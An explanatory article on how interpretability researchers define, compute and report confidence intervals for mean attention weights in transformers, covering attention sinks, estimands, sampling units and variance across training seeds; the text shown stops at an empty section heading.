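# Confidence intervals for mean attention in interpretability research: how to report them and what they show

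## Attention weights, components and confidence intervals

Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, use attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. For each word, the model calculates attention weights, which are the proportions in which it mixes in information from other words. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, often average these weights over many texts and report the average with a confidence interval. The interval is a range that shows how precisely a limited sample determines the average. A paper might report that "head 5.1 gives 0.30 ± 0.01 of its attention to the previous token".

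### How a head calculates its weights

A language model first divides its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. It represents each token position by a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel on the same vectors but have different learned parameters. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, study GPT-2 small, a common test case in the field with twelve layers of twelve heads. They list L4H11 and L5H6 among its previous-token heads. L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4, usually counting from zero, and other papers write it as 4.11.

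At each position a head multiplies the position's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined the rest of the calculation in one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of positions, the dot product of one position's query with the other's key. Dot products tend to grow with d, and very large scores make a network hard to train, so the formula divides the scores by √d. The softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total for its row. This gives the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 in each row. In models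 that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions a weight of zero.

Take the text "The cat sat" and a head with d = 4. Suppose the query at "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the keys are (0, 1, 1, 0) for "The", (1, 1, 0, 1) for "cat" and (1, 0, 2, −1) for "sat". The dot products are 2, 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 = 2 leaves 1, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1.00, which total 11.11, and division by that total yields weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The position "sat" thus gives two thirds of its attention to the token just before it. If the scaled scores at "cat" are 0 and 1, the full set of weights looks like this:

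| From ↓ to → | The | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| sat | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |

The first token has no predecessor, so the table contains only two weights on a previous token, 0.27 and 0.67. Their mean is 0.47. A reported mean attention is the same kind of average over far more positions and texts. Each row sums to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the rest. The full weight must also be distributed among the available tokens, and many heads put much of it on the first token regardless of the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

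### From weights to what a head writes

The softmax is only part of the formula for an attention head's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a head computes a value vector for each token, sums these vectors weighted by attention, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. The head then adds the result to the residual stream, the running total of vectors that all layers share.

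Suppose the value vectors in the example are (10, 0) for "The", (0, 1) for "cat" and (0, 10) for "sat". The mixture at "sat" is

0.24 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 10) = (2.40, 1.57).

The token "cat" has by far the largest weight but makes the smallest contribution, 0.67. "The" contributes 2.40, and "sat" contributes 0.90 with a weight of only 0.09. The output matrix can change the ranking again. For example, a matrix that multiplied the first number by zero would erase the contribution of "The". According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, the product of the query and key matrices determines where information comes from, and the product of the output and value matrices determines what information the head moves.

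An attention weight is therefore one factor in a head's output. That output is then combined with those of the other heads, and later layers may amplify it, cancel it or leave it unused. Researchers have long disputed how well attention weights track influence on the final output.

### Model components and prompt components

Papers report mean attention for model components, which are parts of the network such as heads or layers, and for prompt components, which are parts of the input such as the instruction or a document. The word "component" alone can refer to either.

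In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They averaged each head's attention weight on the previous token across many inputs. Head L1H1 had the highest average, at around 60%. The same head also attends to punctuation and other boundaries in the text, so the remaining 40% was not noise.

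*Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026) reports mean attention to a prompt component in a letter-counting experiment. Language models played ten games in a row within one conversation. In each game, a model saw up to 20 letters, one per turn, and had to decide which of two target letters appeared more often. In four of the models, the researchers measured the share of attention from the position that produces the answer to the letters of the current game, averaged over all heads in five layers. That share fell from 0.0445 in the first three games to 0.0379 in the last three, a change of −0.00652 (95% confidence interval −0.00686 to −0.00618). Because the result is an average over heads, it describes how much attention a stretch of text receives and doesn't describe any individual head. The interval is narrow, but it does not identify the cause of the drop, since by the last games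 the conversation was longer and the models had also accumulated experience and feedback.

Other studies divide up the entire input. *RAVE* (2026) splits the attention of an answer token in image-and-text models among the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far. One of its two example models has no default system prompt, so that segment's share is exactly zero, which reflects the input format rather than how the network distributes attention. A report should always state what kind of thing a number describes, because "the component receives 0.30" alone leaves that unclear.

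### The statistical terms

A confidence interval is calculated for an estimand, the exact quantity, in a stated population, that a study tries to estimate. The phrase "attention to the previous token" does not specify an estimand by itself. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines a previous-token score as the weight that the last token of a sequence gives to the one before it, averaged over a synthetic dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues calculated their previous-token averages twice, once on sequences of random tokens and once on sequences from the model's dataset. These averages have different estimands, so two of them can differ without either being wrong.

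The sampling unit is what researchers draw independently from the population, often a prompt. Xue and colleagues used the whole conversation, because the ten games in each conversation share a history and influence each other. For a claim about an architecture, the unit might be a training run. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares previous-token heads across copies of the same model trained from different random starting points, or seeds.

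Suppose a researcher runs 400 independently drawn prompts through a model and records, for each prompt, the mean attention of head 5.1 to the previous token. The 400 values have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation, s, of 0.10. The standard deviation describes how much the values differ from prompt to prompt. The standard error describes how much the overall mean would vary if the researcher repeated the study with 400 fresh prompts. It equals s/√n, where n is the number of sampling units, which gives 0.10/20 = 0.005. Collecting more prompts shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly the same. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, distinguishes the dispersion of the data from the precision of the mean.

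The usual 95% confidence interval for a mean builds on the standard error:

$$\text{mean} \pm t \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the sample size. OpenStax's *8.2 A Single Population Mean Using the Student's t-Distribution* explains that researchers rarely know the population's standard deviation and have to use the sample's instead, which makes intervals inaccurate when the sample is small. The t multiplier corrects for this. It is 2.145 for 15 observations and about 1.97 for 400. The 400 prompts therefore give 0.30 ± 0.01, or 0.29 to 0.31. With only 15 prompts and the same standard deviation, the interval would be 0.30 ± 0.055. The interval is narrower with 400 prompts because the head's average attention is measured more precisely, not because its attention varies less from prompt to prompt.

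The 95% describes the procedure. If many researchers repeated the study with fresh samples and each calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the estimand, provided the assumptions hold. One assumption is that n counts independent units, so tokens from the same prompt (clustered data) can't each be counted as a separate observation.

Readers need to know what the "±" stands for to interpret these figures. In the 400-prompt study, a standard deviation of 0.01 would mean that the head behaves almost identically on every prompt. A standard error of 0.01 would imply a standard deviation of 0.20 and a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.32. The figures above follow only if 0.01 is half the width of the 95% interval. Mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation is among the most frequent data entry errors in systematic reviews, according to *Common statistical errors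 in systematic reviews*. A letter to a pharmacology journal, *"Mean ± SEM" or "Mean (SD)"?* (2010), recommends putting the standard deviation in brackets after the mean, and favours a 95% confidence interval over a standard error alone. What an interval or error band represents can even change within a paper. Xue and colleagues' interval in the text reflects variation between conversations, while the shaded bands in their plot of the same measure show the standard error across four models.

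### Interventions

Averaging attention weights observes a model without changing it. To find out how a part of the model affects the output, researchers change something inside the model and compare the outputs. Ablation removes or overwrites a part of the model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes versions that set a head's output to zero or replace it with its average over a dataset. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value from another input. A circuit is a small set of model parts that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. In one well-known circuit, a previous-token head supplies information to an induction head in a later layer, which helps the model continue a sequence that has occurred before.

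Researchers can also use ablation to investigate where an attention pattern comes from. Bushnaq and colleagues removed one element of the layer 1 query weights that spans several heads, then measured attention again. Attention to recent tokens fell steeply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. L1H1, at 60%, was the clearest case of a behaviour that several heads share. A confidence interval around the 60% could not have shown that the behaviour was shared, however many texts it was based on.

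Calling head 5.1 a previous-token head in the full sense is a mechanistic claim that the head produces a behaviour by carrying information from each token to the next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* treats the attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for establishing such a function. A reported result that "head 5.1 gives 0.30 ± 0.01 of its attention to the previous token" therefore doesn't establish by itself that the head has this function.

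## Defining the average that is reported

Researchers have to decide which attention weights go into the mean before they can calculate an interval. For every text, each head produces a square table like the one for "The cat sat", with a row for each position that gives attention (the query position) and a column for each position that receives it (the key position). The tables for all heads, layers and texts form a large array, and a mean reduces this array to a single number.

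In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) report that the mean attention to the first token in GPT-2 small is 0.563 ± 0.004, where the ± covers two standard errors. They ran 300 texts of 40 tokens each through the model, which has 144 heads. Causal masking blocks attention to later positions, so each head produces 820 usable weights per text, or about 35 million across all heads and texts. The reported mean covers only the 576,000 weights on the first token from positions 21 to 40 in layers 4 to 11.

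For texts of equal length, the general form is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|H|\,|Q|}\sum_{e \in E}\;\sum_{(l,h) \in H}\;\sum_{i \in Q}\;\sum_{j \in K_i} A_{e,l,h,i,j}$$

where E is the set of texts, H the set of heads (each with its layer), Q the set of query positions, and K_i the key positions that count for query i. For attention to the first token, K_i contains only position 1. For attention to the previous token it contains i − 1, and for attention to a document it contains all the document's tokens.

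### Query positions

Sean Trott, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, gives a clean definition of attention to the previous token:

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the weight that head h gives from token i to the token before it, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. The sum starts at 2 to leave out the first token. For "The cat sat", the formula gives the 0.47 calculated earlier. It gives one value per head and sentence, which can be read as a proportion of the head's attention. Trott also tried dividing by the attention that tokens give themselves, which changed the findings about where in the network such heads sit but not about when they develop. Trott kept the plain average because a ratio needs an arbitrary choice of baseline.

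Even this definition has a problem at position 2, where the previous token is also the first token of the text, which often attracts attention for unrelated reasons. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to the previous token from position 2 and 0.30 from every later position. Its average is 0.33 on a 20-token sentence and 0.42 on a 6-token one.

Sentence length also affects the mean more generally, because even a head that spreads its attention evenly has higher weights at early positions. From position i, it gives each available token a weight of 1/i. On Trott's measure, such a head scores 0.137 on a 20-token sentence and 0.042 on a 100-token one. A reported mean of 0.14 is therefore close to the uniform baseline for 20-token sentences but more than three times the baseline for 100-token ones.

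Ran-Milo and colleagues left out the first 20 positions because early positions have few tokens to attend to, which raises the first token's mean attention even when attention is spread evenly. If each position attended equally to itself and every earlier position, the first token's mean would be 0.107 over all 40 positions and 0.034 over the last 20. Their mean of 0.563 over the last 20 is more than sixteen times 0.034.

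*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) averages the attention a token receives over only the positions that can attend to it. For the token at position k in a text of T tokens, there are T − k + 1 such positions. Dividing by T would count the mask's zeros as low attention, so the token at position 61 of 64 could never score above 4/64, or 0.06. The average includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, so on a 64-token text the first token scores at least 1/64, or 0.016, even if no later token attends to it.

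### Heads and texts

Suppose one of a layer's twelve heads gives 0.60 of its attention to the previous token and the other eleven give 0.05 each. The mean over heads is 0.096, which describes none of the heads. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged over every layer and head of several models and list this loss of detail among the study's limitations.

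The maximum in the same example is 0.60. Trott used the maximum over heads to track previous-token attention through training, which is a suitable measure for checking whether a model has any strong previous-token head. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of heads, because each additional head is another chance for a high value. This alone could explain some of the higher peaks that Trott found in larger models.

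The order of averaging over texts and taking the maximum over heads also matters. If head A gives 0.8 on one text and 0.2 on another, and head B does the reverse, averaging first gives 0.5, while taking the maximum on each text first gives 0.8.

When texts differ in length, researchers must choose whether to weight texts or positions equally. If one text has 10 usable positions and a mean of 0.60, and another has 190 and a mean of 0.20, weighting the texts equally gives 0.40 and weighting the positions equally gives 0.22. The first figure describes an average text and the second an average token, and neither is wrong. Ran-Milo and colleagues avoided the choice by cutting every text to exactly 40 tokens. Their mean therefore covers only the openings of texts, although they found qualitatively equivalent results at other lengths.

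### Attention sinks

The attention sink, usually the first token, is the largest influence on many of these averages. Gu and colleagues counted the heads whose average attention to the first token was above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads exceeded this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for attention sinks, some about their purpose and others about how models form them. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes a widely discussed account in which the softmax forces a head to distribute all its attention weight even when no earlier token is relevant. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is typically small, so attention placed there adds little to the head's output and in effect switches the head off.

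Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that heavy attention to the first token, called an attention sink, is useful because it keeps repeated averaging from making the vectors at different positions too similar. They changed one word in the input of Google's Gemma 7B and tracked how far the change spread to other positions. It spread much further when they removed the special token that marks the start of the text. In small models they trained, sinks were nearly absent at a context length of 128 tokens and common at longer lengths.

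*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives the softmax account firmer support with a proof about a specific task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that makes almost no error on this task must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every non-trigger position. Replacing the softmax with a function whose outputs need not sum to one lets a model solve the task without a sink. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position.

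None of this determines how a trained model singles out the first token, and the evidence there differs between models:

- In Llama-2-7B, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Its vector escapes the averaging that evens out the others. When they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new sink.
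- In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink depends on position information. Giving the first position the position vector of the second cut the mean from 0.563 to 0.017, whereas erasing the first token's own content left it at 0.561.

Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks even though each lacks some part of the GPT-2 mechanism, so sinks probably have no single cause.

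Researchers also disagree about what the sink holds. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, a 2026 comparison of attention designs, describes two readings of the sink, as a null position for heads with nothing to attend to or as a staging area where the model stores information for later. Leaving the first token out of a mean is harmless if the sink is a null position, but discards real information flow if it is a staging area.

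Omitting the start token from the input can almost eliminate the attention sink. Barbero and colleagues trained a model in which this token always came first. When they removed it, the share of heads that passed the 0.3 threshold fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the model's prediction error rose sharply. A reported mean attention therefore needs a note on whether the input included the start token.

A count of heads above an attention threshold is easily mistaken for a mean. Barbero and colleagues write that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the start token, but the table in the section they cite for details shows that 78% of heads give the token at least 0.8 of their attention. The mean could therefore be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.96. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of threshold has no principled basis, and their count of heads above it tends to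 fall as texts get longer.

### The anomaly at distance 100

To measure how attention declines with distance, Dangal and Shakya drew 30 query positions at random from each text and, at distances from 5 to 100 tokens, averaged the weight on the token that far back. In GPT-2, the mean fell from 0.0184 at distance 5 to 0.0015 at distance 80 and 0.0017 at 95, then jumped to 0.0156 at 100. In Llama-3.2-1B and OPT-1.3B, the mean at distance 100 was 267% and 157% higher, respectively, than at distance 5.

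The cause was the attention sink. At exactly this distance, the sampled target could be the first token. This would happen if queries were drawn only from position 100 onwards, counting from zero, because shorter distances could then never reach the first token. In most of GPT-2's layers, the first token receives about 0.56 of the attention. At that level, the mean would rise from 0.0017 to 0.0156 if the first token were the target in just one sampled pair in forty.

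Dangal and Shakya excluded distance 100 from their analysis. They could spot the problem because they had nineteen neighbouring distances for comparison. The mean at distance 100 alone would not have revealed it, and repeating the measurement with the same sampling scheme would have reproduced the error. The means at distance 95 are also slightly above those at 80 in all three models, so other early positions may still have some influence.

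Their baseline is also too high. They compare the means at distance 80, which lie between 0.0011 and 0.0021, with a uniform share of 1/80, or 0.0125. But a query with a token 80 places behind it can usually attend to many more than 80 tokens. For queries spread evenly over positions 100 to 511 of a full-length text, uniform attention would give an average share of about 0.004. The measured means are lower than this by a factor of two to four, rather than six to eleven. As the researchers note, part of the decline with distance is arithmetic, because the same total of 1 has to cover a growing context.

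### Segments of a prompt

Researchers can either add up or average the attention weights on a prompt component's tokens. Suppose an answer position gives 0.30 of its attention to a 10-token instruction, including 0.25 to the instruction's first token, and 0.70 to a 190-token document.

| | Instruction | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Total under even spreading | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Per token | 0.030 | 0.0037 |
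| Total without the first token | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Per token without the first token | 0.0056 | 0.0037 |
| The same after rescaling | 0.0074 | 0.0049 |

The document receives more than twice as much total attention as the instruction, but the instruction receives eight times as much per token. Most of that lead comes from one token, and excluding that token lowers the per-token ratio to 1.5. Dividing the remaining weights by 0.75 makes them sum to 1 again and changes both per-token averages, but not their ratio.

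Differences of this kind occur in real models. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) reports both measures for models that take images and text. In the deeper layers, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) received 85% of all attention and 472 times as much attention per token as the image. Since the system prompt comes first, it probably contains the sink, and neither measure separates the sink from the instructions.

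Averaging per token also has a weakness, because the tokens in a segment can differ greatly. *What's in the Image?* (2024) found that a few image tokens receive most of the high weights, and that a model kept much of its performance with only the top 5% of image tokens. An average over all image tokens then describes few of them well. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, instead took the largest weight when an input had several tokens of one type, such as nouns. This favours types with many tokens, for the same reason that a maximum over heads favours models with many heads.

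*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) describes removing the sink, by setting the start token's column to zero, as standard practice. If the remaining attention is then rescaled to sum to one, the reported mean depends on whether the rescaling is done before or after averaging across heads. For example, suppose the sink takes 0.98 of the attention in one head, and the instruction and the document take 0.01 each. A second head has no sink, and the instruction takes 0.10 and the document 0.90. Rescaling each head first gives the instruction 0.50 and 0.10, a mean of 0.30. Averaging first and then rescaling gives it 0.11. The results differ because rescaling first gives the 0.02 left in the nearly inactive head the same weight as all the attention in the active one.

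### The sum-to-one constraint

If the instruction's share in the example rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the document's share must fall from 0.70 to 0.60. A paper that reports both "more attention to the instruction" and "less attention to the document" has reported the same result twice. With two segments, each share is 1 minus the other, so their standard deviations are equal and their correlation is exactly −1. With more segments, the correlation between any two shares is generally weaker, but each share is still determined by the others, and intervals for differences between segments must account for this dependence.

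The sink usually takes a share of the attention, whether or not the paper lists it as a segment. If the first token's weight grows from 0.25 to 0.50, the instruction's other tokens and the document can both lose a third of their attention while the ratio between them stays the same. In a single row of a single head, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on those two tokens' scores. Reporting that ratio alongside the shares helps distinguish a shift between the segments from a change in the sink, although averaging over heads makes the two harder to tell apart.

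In some newer models the weights on real tokens no longer sum to 1. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes how each head in OpenAI's gpt-oss models has a learned extra score that takes up attention without belonging to any token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves what such a term does when it enters the softmax total. If Z is the sum of the exponentials for the real tokens and b is the extra score, each ordinary weight α becomes

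$$\tilde{\alpha} = \alpha \times \frac{Z}{Z + e^{b}}$$

At "sat" in the earlier example, Z was 11.11 and the weights were 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. With b = 2, the multiplier is 0.60 and the weights become 0.15, 0.40 (for the previous token) and 0.05. Their ranking doesn't change. Other designs keep the sum of the weights at 1 and add a gate that can shrink the head's output. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no sink in models of this type, which leaves more attention for the other tokens. Differences in a document's mean attention across these architectures therefore partly reflect where each one puts surplus attention.

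### Two-peaked distributions

A mean can also be a value that the head hardly ever produces. Barbero and colleagues found a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends mostly to the start token. Ran-Milo reproduces a similar finding from earlier work on Llama 2-7B, where a head shows varied attention patterns on computer code but concentrates on the first token on Wikipedia text.

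Suppose such a head gives the first token 0.95 of its attention on Wikipedia text and 0.05 on code. The mean is 0.68 in a sample that is 70% Wikipedia and 30% code, and 0.32 if those proportions are reversed. The head behaves the same way in both samples, and its attention to the first token is never close to either mean. The mixture of texts is therefore part of the estimand, and the 0.563 for GPT-2 is the mean for an equal mixture of ordinary language, mathematics problems and code.

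In the experiments that accompany the proof, Ran-Milo fixed the trigger at position 8 and plotted the mean and standard deviation over 1,000 examples for each pair of positions, so the active and inactive states appear in different rows. Nobody controls where the triggers fall in natural text, but a histogram of the per-text means, or a separate mean for each kind of text, can reveal two groups that a single average would hide.

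## What counts as a run or an example

Papers report mean attention "over five runs" or "over 1,000 examples", but "run" and "example" can each refer to several procedures. A run can mean passing the same text through the same model again or training a new model. The standard error can be computed with any of these counts as n, but the interval describes a different population in each case.

| What the researcher repeats | What can change | What the interval describes |
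|---|---|---|
| The calculation on a fixed text | Rounding, at most | The same number again |
| The sampling of an output | The text the model writes | Outputs of this model for these prompts |
| The draw of texts from one test set | Which of its texts enter the mean | That test set |
| The wording of the prompts | Phrasing | Phrasings that the rewording method can produce |
| Fine-tuning | The result of the added training | Fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model |
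| Training from scratch | Starting weights, often also data order | Models that this training procedure produces |

### Repeating a calculation or sampling an output

The attention weights on a fixed text depend only on the text and the model's parameters, so running the same prompt five times gives the same weights each time. If a researcher ran the 400 prompts from the earlier example five times and used n = 2,000, the standard error would fall from 0.005 to 0.0022 without any new information.

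In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) searched one trained model, Pythia-410M, for small sets of heads that influence its choice between two answers. Their prompts consisted mainly of repeated symbols in one of four orderings, three of which involved no randomness. For those three, five executions with different seeds selected identical heads. They note that this agreement doesn't test stability over new prompts. When they compared two selection methods, they gave a confidence interval only for the fourth ordering, a random shuffle.

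Repeated passes can differ slightly because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), in fast software this order depends partly on how many requests are processed together, so the same prompt can produce different outputs alone and in a batch. Such differences should barely move a mean attention weight on a fixed text. They matter more when the model generates the text, because a small difference can flip a near tie between two candidate tokens and change everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different outputs across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly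 all the variation in that token's probability.

Language models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers and carry information. The attention in 50 sampled answers to one prompt can be used to calculate a confidence interval for mean attention over the answers this model gives to that prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between answers to the same prompt prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness and score 50 and 52. Rerunning them on the same questions reproduces both scores, so it cannot show that a fresh set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about 5.

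### Redrawing texts from a fixed set

A similar problem arises when researchers repeatedly draw samples from one test set. For example, a researcher might draw 100 of the same 400 prompts at random, calculate the mean, and repeat this 1,000 times. The 400 prompts have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the 1,000 sample means have a standard deviation of about 0.009. Treating them as independent runs gives a standard error of 0.0003 and a 95% interval from 0.2995 to 0.3005.

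This interval is correct for the mean of the 400 prompts, which the researcher could have calculated exactly in a single pass. More redraws narrow the interval around the same number. Another 400 prompts from the same source would have a different mean, typically about 0.005 away. For the source as a whole, the interval is still 0.29 to 0.31, and only new prompts can narrow it.

The bootstrap, a common method for calculating confidence intervals, also redraws texts. It repeatedly draws a sample of 400 prompts with replacement, computes each sample's mean, and uses the standard deviation of those means, here about 0.005, as the standard error. It doesn't divide that standard deviation by the square root of the number of redraws, so extra redraws make the estimate steadier without shrinking the interval.

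According to the news site Executive Gov, the US standards agency NIST estimates two quantities for AI benchmarks: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to mean attention. A researcher who has run the model on every text in a set knows the set's mean without sampling error, and needs an interval only when estimating the mean for a wider population.

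Results generalize only to a wider population that resembles the texts tested. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* used ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For the smallest models, Trott plotted each story's results separately and found that previous-token attention developed at nearly the same time in all ten. This is good evidence that the choice of story mattered little, but it doesn't show that the results would be the same for computer code.

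### Rewording the prompts

Test prompts often share a form, and the mean can depend on it. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models handle ambiguous nouns such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb", where the first word settles the meaning. In Pythia-14M, head 2 of layer 3 gave that first word 0.76 of its attention on average. When the researchers inserted a phrase such as "kind of" between the two words, head 2 attended mainly to the last inserted word, while head 1 of the same layer still attended to the word that settles the meaning.

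All the original sentences put that word directly before the noun. More sentences of this form would have narrowed the interval around 0.76 without showing the dependence on position. The insertion moves a word as well as changing the phrasing, so a stricter paraphrase might have had a smaller effect. Either way, an interval over reworded prompts covers only the kinds of rewording the researchers tried.

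### Training again

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a smaller dataset. Random choices such as the order of the examples affect the result, so researchers can repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds. An interval over these repeats describes fine-tuned versions of the one pretrained model they all started from.

To support a claim about a whole training procedure, researchers have to repeat the training from new random weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, with different starting weights and data orders. They distinguish a single trained copy, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it. They also fine-tuned every copy five times on each of several language tasks, and their statistical method can account for variation across pretraining seeds, fine-tuning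 seeds and test examples together.

On most tasks the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies, but it scored higher than all of them on one task and lower on another, perhaps partly because the training set-up differed slightly. A researcher who studied only the original would have mistaken these two scores for typical ones. Training each copy took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, which helps explain why most studies use a single published model.

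### Dividing up the variance

Statisticians separate these sources by splitting the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose a researcher trains several copies of a model, gives all of them the same prompts, and measures the attention in one or more sampled answers to each prompt. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of a single measurement is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}\times\text{prompt}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}$$

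- The between-seed part is large if some copies have higher mean attention than others across all prompts.
- The between-prompt part is large if some prompts produce higher attention in every copy.
- The interaction is large if the copies differ in which prompts produce high attention.
- The within-prompt part covers repeated measurements on one prompt in one copy, such as different sampled answers. It is zero for repeated passes over a fixed text.

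Suppose the four parts of the variance are 0.0036, 0.0064, 0.0016 and 0.0020. Only the last three apply within a single copy. They add up to 0.0100, which gives the standard deviation of 0.10 from the earlier example, so the standard error with 400 prompts and one answer each is 0.005. A claim about the training procedure also involves the first part, because the copy is itself one random draw, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The standard error is then about 0.060, twelve times as large. Using 40,000 prompts would leave it at about 0.060, but training nine copies and running each on the same 400 prompts would reduce it to about 0.020.

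A study of one copy of a model can't estimate between-seed variation, because the seed's effect shifts every measurement in that copy by the same amount and so doesn't change their spread.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated confidence intervals that leave out a source of variation. The study concerns evaluation scores, some of which come from other models acting as judges. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because the extra items narrowed the intervals without correcting the error that the particular prompt wording and judge introduced into the average.

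How much each source contributes to the variance depends on the measurement. In one safety benchmark, Messing traced 43.8% of the variance of the mean to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. In a multiple-choice test without judges, 72.2% came from differences between questions in the same category and 2.7% from all terms involving wording. These percentages are for scores and may be quite different for attention weights. Messing's advice to start with a small pilot study that varies several factors at once applies to both.

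The pilot's design determines which sources of variation a researcher can separate. Messing crosses prompt variants with items, so every item appears in every variant and a researcher can see when one variant raises all the scores. *Brittlebench* (2026) nests rewordings within items, so each item has its own rewordings and there is no separate term for a general effect of one wording. Its main analysis also lacks a separate term for variation between runs, so *Brittlebench* treats its estimate for wording as an upper bound.

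### Previous-token attention across training seeds

Trott measured how much the training seed affects previous-token attention, using Pythia models, which have published copies trained from different seeds. Trott took nine copies at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and recorded the highest average previous-token attention of any head in each of the 36 models at 16 points during training.

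Models of every size developed strong previous-token attention at around 1,000 training steps, after roughly 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. Larger models developed it slightly earlier and more steeply. One smooth curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variance in the maximum. The curves of two models of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes.

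A correlation of 0.99 shows that two curves rise together, but not that they reach the same height. If one copy's maximum were always half of another's, the correlation would be exactly 1. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about when previous-token attention develops than about its mean value in a new copy.

The location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter copies, the strongest previous-token heads tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, and agreement between model sizes was weaker still. Rivière and Trott found the same split for attention to disambiguating words. The head that attended to them most was in layer 3 in about half of the nine copies and in layer 4 in the rest. If the maximum in layer 3 were 0.75 in the copies where the head develops there and 0.15 in the others, the average over copies would be around 0.45, even though no copy has that value.

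Trott didn't test what these heads contribute to the models' predictions, so the study doesn't show whether heads with the same attention pattern in different copies also have the same function.

### Matching heads between copies

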